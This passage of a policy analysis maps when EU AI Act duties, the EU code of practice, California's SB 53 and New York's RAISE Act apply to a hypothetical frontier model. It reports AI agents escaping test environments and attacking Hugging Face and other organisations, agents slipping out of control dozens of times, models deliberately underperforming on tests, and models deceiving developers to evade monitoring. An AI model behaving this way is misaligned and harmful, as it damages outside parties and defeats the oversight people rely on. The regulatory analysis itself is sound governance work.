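There are two dates in February because the guidelines are unclear about when the duty to assess risk begins. The Commission wants providers to assess risk throughout the model's life, which starts on 1 February, but it also writes that the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, which here is 9 February. The difference is only eight days for a model this large, but it could be much longer for one that passes 10^25 near the end of its training.

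Developers collect most of their text before the main training run, so a copyright policy that a developer first applied on 1 February would come after much of the copying. But the Commission allows a company to write one policy for all its models, and an established developer will already have one.

All of these duties continue after release. The provider must keep the documentation current and continue assessing risk for as long as the model is in use, and a voluntary code of practice sets out when to do the assessments. Publishing the weights makes little difference to these duties. The Act exempts open-source providers from some of the documentation requirements, but not if their model poses systemic risk.

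### Enforcement since August 2026

To enforce these duties, the Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models before release. This power is the most relevant in the months between the notice and market placement, when there is no model on the market to withdraw.

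The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

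The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Many were about copyright and went to companies that had not published their training summary or had ignored informal questions. The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers about security, in particular how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing the model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety advice, and how they monitored a model's use after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

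Information requests have limits because the Commission must still trust much of what companies tell it, especially about compute. Developers calculate their own totals, and no outsider sees the chips running. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil society groups, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check such figures. The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That may be enough to read the notices, but checking the compute behind each one would take much more work.

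Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were a harder test of the Act. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. Availability matters because the research exclusion is a much better defence for a model that nobody in the EU can yet use.

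According to Uuk, the Commission sent both companies further questions in October, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers questioned whether the Act applied. Both incidents happened during testing, and Article 2(8) excludes testing before market placement.

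The Commission could reply that the same article does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, but an agent that escapes from a simulated environment hardly fits the Act's definition. Such testing must be temporary, test a system for its intended purpose, and take place outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data, and nobody meant to test the agent on real companies. The lifecycle argument looks more promising. If the models were already on the EU market, or their developers meant to put them there, the Commission can argue that the duty to assess risk also covered the tests.

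The Commission seems to be preparing to argue something similar. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that it was getting ready to open formal investigations into both companies, in December or possibly January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies. If it fines either company, that company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which could then rule on how much of a model's development the Act covers.

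## The EU code of practice: when systemic risk must be assessed

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risk, but it sets no dates for doing so. A voluntary code of practice provides a timetable in its Safety and Security chapter. A company that follows the chapter writes down its approach to risk early in training, runs light tests as the model develops, and completes a full assessment before placing the model on the EU market.

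### Legal standing and signatories

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI code of practice* (2025). It came out on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is for the few providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

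Following the code makes compliance easier to show, but the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could still expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also draws on the code when judging those other means.

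The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must meet the transparency and copyright duties in its own way. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Many of the 21 probably have no model that the safety chapter covers. The chapter's chairs wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

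Signing also affects the dispute over whether the Act applies during training. In the chapter's opening recital, signatories accept that they should assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, so it would be awkward for them to argue that they had no reason to assess the risks of their summer 2026 tests. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act.

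### The framework, due early in training

A Safety and Security Framework is a company's written account of how it manages systemic risk across its models. The company must confirm the framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model or two weeks before placing that model on the market, whichever is earlier. Confirming it means getting the approvals that the company's own governance rules require. The company must then give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation.

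If the example developer notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027, its framework is due on 1 March. By then the main training run is in its fifth week and has used about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer must get the framework to the AI Office by 8 March. If it notified the Commission on 18 January instead, the framework would be due on 15 February.

The deadline of two weeks before placement matters mostly when a model crosses the compute threshold unexpectedly, close to release. If a model passes 10^25 FLOP during post-training, three weeks before its planned release, the company has two weeks to send the notice but only one week to confirm its framework, unless it postpones the release.

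The framework must describe and justify when the company will run lighter tests and the criteria it will use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached so far. The AI Office therefore learns about the example developer's methods and expectations five months before the release, but does not yet see any results for the model.

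An established company will already have a framework and needs only to keep it current. It must review the framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework no longer works or that staff are not following it.

### Lighter evaluations at trigger points

Between the notice and the full assessment, the company runs what the chapter calls lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests. These don't have to meet the chapter's standards for rigorous testing. The company runs them at trigger points it sets in advance. It can define these points by time, training compute or stage of development, or by events that mostly come later, such as giving more users access, connecting the model to new tools, or letting it use more computation on each answer.

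The example developer might decide to test its model at 10^25 FLOP and each time the total doubles after that. Those tests would fall on 9 February, 17 February, 6 March and 8 April 2027. It could also test the model at the end of the main training run on 11 May and at the end of post-training on 10 June. After release, it could test the model again before connecting it to anything new.

If a light test gives a worrying result, the company has to look more closely and may need to do a full assessment early. However, a company with no previous framework has until 1 March to write one, so it could train for four weeks before setting any trigger points.

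### The full assessment before placement

The company must complete the full assessment before it places the model on the market. The chapter does not require a full assessment before the company's own staff start using the model, unless something else has already made one necessary.

The company first identifies the risks. Samwald and colleagues name four that every signatory must consider:

- helping someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause such an accident
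- people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down the model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulating large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and write scenarios for how each risk could cause harm.

It then analyses each risk by gathering outside information, such as research and records of past incidents, testing the model, working out how the harm could occur, and estimating how likely and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a number or a word like "moderate". The tests must bring out the model's full abilities, so the testers have to try at least as hard as the people likely to misuse it. They also have to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is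 appropriate for testing most risks.

Independent outsiders must also test the model. A company can skip this if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty.

Next, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable, usually by comparing the model with a series of risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary that OpenAI (2026) released on 28 May, has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model reaches the second if, for instance, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

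The decision must include a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

If the risks are not acceptable, the company can't proceed. It must add safeguards, restrict or cancel the release as necessary, and then repeat the assessment. It can reuse any earlier work that is still valid.

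The example developer has ten weeks for all this, from the end of post-training on 10 June to the release on 19 August. If it starts 20 business days of testing on 10 June, it will finish on 7 July and have six weeks to judge the results, fix problems and write everything up. If it waits until 22 July, testing alone will last until the day before release. A public call for outside testers would have to open by 13 May to close before testing starts on 10 June, so the developer should begin looking for them around the end of the main training run.

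### The model report

The company records the assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report and must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The company can redact passages only where national security law requires it.

The main part is a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, together with the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. The report also covers the following:

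- how the company developed the model, how it expects people to use it, and what instructions it gives the model
- the results of the tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside testers
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

The AI Office does not have to approve the report, and the provider can release the model before the office has read it. For the example model, the provider can submit the report on the morning of 19 August and give the first customers access by noon. The Commission could use its enforcement powers to ask for test results earlier, but it would have to take the initiative.

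A company can send the report up to 15 business days late (by 9 September for the example model) if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim report. The interim report must give the company's reasons for proceeding and any developments that change the wider risk landscape. The company must still do the assessment before the release.

### When the company must assess the model again

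A company must update its report, and repeat the assessment as far as necessary, when it has reason to believe that its argument for acceptable risk no longer holds. The reason may be that further post-training or new tools have made the model more capable, that people have started using it differently, or that better testing methods have shown the old results were wrong. Serious incidents and near misses are also reasons to update the report, and the company must separately report serious incidents within days.

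A company may have to reassess its model after an incident involving that model or a similar one from another company. For example, if one company's agent escapes from a test environment, competitors with similar models may have to reassess them.

If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do both. It must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of the report's confirmation, although the 15-day extension is available here too. If the example developer fine-tunes its model every month after release, most of the new versions will probably change little and need no new report, but the developer must assess any version that gives the model a substantial new skill before releasing it.

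Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe.

For the example model, the dates are as follows, ignoring public holidays:

| Step | Deadline in the chapter | Example model |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the framework | Four weeks after the notice, and two weeks before placement | 1 March 2027 |
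| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after confirmation | 8 March 2027 |
| Run lighter evaluations | At trigger points the company sets | For instance 9 February to 10 June 2027, then after release |
| Complete the full assessment | Before placement | By 18 August 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the model report | By placement | 19 August 2027 |
| Deliver a late model report | 15 business days after placement | 9 September 2027 |
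| Update the model report | At least every six months | 19 February 2028 |
| Review the framework | Every 12 months after placement | 19 August 2028 |

### Similarly safe models

A company has less to do if its new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", which must either have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through the full assessment. The company must also know the reference model well. It can assume it does for its own models, but for a competitor's model it needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.

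The new model must not create any materially different way for harm to occur. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk, and must have no other known difference that would make it more dangerous. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

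A model that qualifies does not need outside testers, and one that qualifies for every risk does not need updates every six months either. The company still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and explain the comparison in its report. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

The example model is unlikely to qualify, because a new flagship normally outscores its predecessors. It could become the reference for a smaller, cheaper version that the developer releases in November 2027.

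### Who chooses the tests and the limits

The chapter specifies when the full assessment must be complete, but each company decides when to run the lighter tests and how much risk to accept. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, and that companies do not have to disclose decisions such as when to stop testing.

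The complaint about disclosure is overstated for signatories, because they must justify their trigger points and criteria in the framework and explain in the model report how they decided to proceed. The complaint about definitions is stronger. GovAI finds that companies' biological risk evaluations use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes them hard to compare. The AI Office therefore might not be able to tell which of two models is more dangerous, even from thorough reports on both.

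CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says an advantage of setting the criteria in advance is that a company cannot relax them when it wants to release a particular model. This protection is limited, because a company can update its framework at any time if it explains the change and shows the AI Office the new version within five business days. The framework may also include a "marginal-risk" clause, which typically lets the company consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. A competitor's careless release could then loosen the company's limits without any change to the framework's text. Signatories and the AI Office discussed these clauses at a meeting on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

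The best reason for leaving the choice to companies is that fixed test points would become outdated. In July 2025 the chapter's chairs warned that the Act's own threshold of 10^25 FLOP might soon no longer single out the most advanced models, since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. A compulsory test at, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have the same problem. Anthropic, which benefits from the code's flexible standards, also praised them when it announced that it would sign.

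This is a good argument against requiring tests at fixed amounts of compute, but a poor one against requiring them at fixed stages. Every model reaches the end of main training, the end of post-training and a first day of internal use, however much compute it takes. The code could require a light test at each of these points and let companies add their own. It already requires report updates at least every six months, whatever the model's size.

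OpenAI's public summary suggests that the lack of a minimum matters. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, and its two examples of trigger points are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. Neither depends on training compute or a stage of training. With only these triggers, the example developer could go from 1 February to the full assessment in the summer without a scheduled test. However, OpenAI does mention that risk assessment may happen during development, and the full framework it sends to the AI Office may be more specific.

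The summary is looser than the chapter in two other places. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the chapter requires tiers for all four named risks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI also considers a six-monthly update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, whereas the chapter makes an exception only if they have not changed.

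OpenAI is only one signatory, and others may be stricter. Of the twelve companies with published safety policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), seven, including Google, have signed at least the safety chapter. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "Tracked Capability Levels", which trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A trigger based on capabilities should stay useful for longer than one based on compute. But a company has to test a model to find out whether it has reached such a level, so it still needs a testing schedule. METR's (2025) sample framework for an invented developer sets specific trigger points throughout development and deployment, which suggests that companies could be more precise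 without much difficulty.

A revision of the code could add minimum test points. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. A two-year schedule would put the first review in July 2027, a month before the example model's release. The Commission does not appear to have changed the chapter so far. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, still interprets the 2025 text's measures. It focuses on who inside a company must oversee, manage and check systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist for assigning those jobs.

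## California's SB 53: duties before, at and apart from release

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) can apply to a frontier AI developer from the first day of training, but it never requires the developer to tell the state that it is training a model. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model when they release it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models in-house. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

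### Whom the law covers, and from which day

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model, or "initiated the training" of one, and has used or intends to use that much compute. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

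SB 53 therefore applies to a company only once it starts training a model. The revoked federal order also applied to companies that had merely shown an intent to develop one.

Read literally, the two definitions can make a company a frontier developer before it has a frontier model. The example developer becomes a frontier developer on 1 February 2027, when it starts its main run, because it intends to use 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in all. Its model does not pass 10^26 FLOP until 25 April, 83 days later. If "was trained" means that training must be over, the gap lasts until 11 May, or even until post-training ends on 10 June.

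A court could close the gap by reading the definitions of developer and model together. Nobody can initiate the training of a frontier model unless an unfinished model can count as one, and the act requires courts to interpret it liberally. However, the legislature included "intends to use" in the definition of the developer but not in that of the model. The argument for closing the gap seems slightly better to the extent that it gives effect to every word, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

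The answer matters most for preventing theft of the model's weights. A developer's framework must cover how it secures "unreleased model weights", and the law defines a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model. On the literal reading, the framework need not cover the example model's weights until late April, although they are worth stealing well before then.

The law's whistleblower protections avoid this problem because they refer to foundation models, which have no compute threshold. A frontier developer may not silence or punish an employee who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee of the example developer who sees such a danger on 1 March could safely report it to the Attorney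 General. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's main definitions. It must consider how well a developer can tell, before it starts training, whether the law will cover it.

### The framework: a duty that comes with status

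A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, among them:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it tests for them
- the mitigations it applies when a model reaches one
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased weights
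- its response to critical safety incidents
- the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around the company's oversight

The law sets no grace period, so a company training its first frontier model seems to need a published framework on the day training starts. For the example developer, that would be 1 February 2027. If the developer has trained a frontier model before, it will already have needed a framework.

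This is also the only part of the law that calls for a decision before anyone uses the model. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and mitigations when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads this as requiring companies to explain why they believe their measures are adequate, but the text only requires a company to describe its approach to the review. The law also lets the company decide what counts as extensive use.

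The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The example developer could therefore relax its framework on 18 August, release the model on 19 August, and publish the change as late as 17 September. This would be risky, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, and an outdated version on the company's website might count as one. Signatories of the EU code must show the AI Office a changed framework within five business days, but they don't have to publish it.

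### The transparency report: a duty that comes with release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

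A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and anything else it did to follow its framework. It can include all this in a system card, the technical document developers commonly publish with a new model.

Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition has no condition about payment or place, so free access for one company in Tokyo would count. It excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so the example developer can give its model to outside testers in June without publishing anything.

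A preview programme is harder to classify. Suppose the developer gives 50 companies early access in July and asks for their comments. If the companies mostly try the model out, the programme is probably evaluation. If they build the model into products that their own customers use, it looks like deployment, and the report is already late. The law has no test for deciding which purpose is the main one. This question hardly arises in the EU, where a first supply to a single European customer would probably count as release.

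The developer also has some say over when it owes another report, because its framework must set out how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to require one. A company that fine-tunes its model every month could set a high threshold, but it would have to publish that threshold.

California's report is much less detailed than the model report under the EU code, but anyone can read it. Companies may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The EU code allows redactions only where national security law requires them, a stricter rule that is easier to accept because the report goes to a regulator.

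### Internal-use summaries: a duty that comes with the calendar

A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a California Assembly analysis.

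Because the company sets the schedule, a summary can be due at any stage of a model's development or use. Suppose the example developer reports at the end of each calendar quarter. If it finishes assessing internal use before its staff start using the model on 10 June, the summary is due on 30 June, seven weeks before the release. If it finishes on 5 July, the summary is not due until 30 September, six weeks after the release.

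The duty also requires a company to summarise only the assessments it has carried out. If it has carried out none, it may be in breach of its framework, which must describe how it assesses these risks.

### No standard beyond the developer's own

SB 53 does not forbid anyone to train, use or release a model. It gives no official the power to delay a release, and it sets no maximum level of risk for a model. If the example developer's tests show in July that the model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, SB 53 still lets the developer release it in August, unless the developer's own framework rules that out.

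The framework is therefore the closest thing to a safety standard in the law, and the company writes it. This gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, since a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to withhold any model above a defined threshold. Publication weakens this incentive somewhat, because researchers and competitors can compare the frameworks and point out the vague ones.

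Only the Attorney General can seek a fine, and only from a large frontier developer. The developer can be fined if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million. The law has no rule for counting violations when a breach goes on for weeks.

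A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group, with revenue just above $500 million, while the EU can fine a company 3% of its turnover. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty section does not mention them. Their employees can still sue over retaliation for speaking up.

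### The example model under SB 53

For the example model, assuming that its developer has no earlier frontier model and reports at the end of each quarter, the dates are:

| Duty | What starts it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Starting to train, with enough revenue | 1 February 2027 |
| Protect whistleblowers | Starting to train | 1 February 2027 |
| Apply the framework to this model | Passing 10^26 FLOP, on the literal reading | 25 April 2027 |
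| Send a summary on internal use | The company's schedule | 30 June 2027 |
| Publish the transparency report | Release | By 19 August 2027 |
| Review the framework | One year passing | By 1 February 2028 |

The first date happens to match the deadline for the EU notice, which informs the Commission that this model exists and how much compute it will use. But California gets a general document about how the company treats its models, and may first hear of the example model from the summary in June or the public announcement in August.

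### The stricter bill of 2024

California nearly had a law that applied before training. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate, an unusual step for a state bill, as Pho recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

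Under SB 1047, the example developer would have needed its security and off switch in place by 31 January 2027. A company can guard its servers and plan a shutdown without knowing what the model will be able to do, so the usual objection to early duties, that nobody can judge a model that doesn't exist yet, has little force against these two requirements. The objection applies better to the safety protocol, because the developer would have had to plan tests and safeguards for abilities it could only guess at.

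After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency and a way to check what companies disclose, and SB 53 followed that September.

### The first year

Most leading developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, and the legislature acknowledged this in the act's findings. The law turned this voluntary practice into a commitment that the Attorney General can enforce. OpenAI and Google published new or updated frameworks in 2026. California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law so far.

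SB 53's first serious test, in July 2026, went badly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, and the state decided that this did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident, according to Pho. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. Late amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The law does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside tests meant to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Wiener thinks choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 was a mistake.

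SB 53 might also have applied if a company's testing departed from its own framework, which is a violation whether or not it causes any injury. But to prove a violation, the Attorney General has to know what happened inside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

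Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

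The complaint describes hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards when testing experimental models, missed signs that agents had escaped, and realised what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also accuses OpenAI of losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, as Barmann reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

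Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order to stop OpenAI's risky activities. Such an order would cover testing before release, which SB 53 gives the state no power to stop. But a judge would issue it only after the harm was done, and would have to apply very general law to a highly technical practice. These drawbacks may be the best argument for putting specific duties in a statute.

The Carnegie Endowment returned to the law in November with a report on how to implement it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. It defends SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma, because making companies disclose what they know about risk gives lawmakers better evidence for the next law. On this view, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and then checks what they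 report.

SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on checking them. The Office of Emergency Services can receive summaries and review incident reports, but the law gives it no right to inspect a company or repeat a test. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. They also call for a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. Several choices are still open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports. The office's first annual report on those incidents, with the companies' names removed, is due from 1 January 2027.

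### What California added in 2026

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that could provide some of the missing checks. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law seems to require developers to hire a verifier or auditor, since Newsom separately asked officials whether the state should do so.

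The Governor of California made that request in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September. The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 to carry out the first steps under the law on auditors. The first deadline is ten days before the example model's main training run ends, and the second is more than three months after the model's release.

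The order also asked the agency for advice by 16 November 2026 on four possible changes to the law:

- placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- having them verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- counting more losses of control as critical safety incidents

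The kill switch came from the bill Newsom had vetoed, as Kuang pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). Widening the definition of an incident would directly address the Hugging Face problem.

According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, the agency went further than the questions. It recommended that the state set baseline safety standards itself and that companies undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

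These changes would reverse the main choices in SB 53. Developers would no longer write their own standards, and outsiders would examine a model long before its release. Testing throughout training would also make the definitions' wording matter more, because a rule limited to models that were "trained" with more than 10^26 operations could not cover most of the main training run.

They are still proposals, which the legislature would have to pass. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor would decide whether to sign them. The example developer can expect the current SB 53 to apply when it starts training on 1 February.

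## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York and Illinois have laws that closely follow California's SB 53. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, a month before the example model's main training run. In both states, a large frontier developer may not develop a model until it has told the state who owns the company and whom to contact. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an outside auditor. New York briefly had a much stricter law, which prohibited developers from using or releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and its replacement three months later.

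### Three versions of the RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025. The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a yearly independent audit and required a company to publish a safety protocol before training its first large model. That early protocol could leave out testing procedures, since a company can plan its security before it has a model to test. The version the legislature passed in June required neither the audit nor the early protocol.

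Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. As signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer to publish a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model, send a copy to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. It also barred the developer from deploying the model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing serious crimes on its own.

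"Deploy" had an unusually broad meaning that included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, developing or evaluating it or complying with the law. Staff who used the model to write ordinary company software would have deployed it. Staff who used it to build its successor probably would have too, because the exception for evaluation included the words "other frontier models" and the exception for development did not.

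The March 2026 amendment repealed this text and put California's template in its place:

| | First bill, March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main size test for developers | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety document due | Before training for newcomers, otherwise before deployment | Before deployment | From the start of training |
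| Developer's own use counts as deployment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bar on deployment at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 5% of training compute cost | $10 million | $1 million |

The December text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after signing. On 27 March, Hochul signed the amendment that postponed the start to 2027, so the strict version was apparently in force for eight days.

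### Why New York changed course

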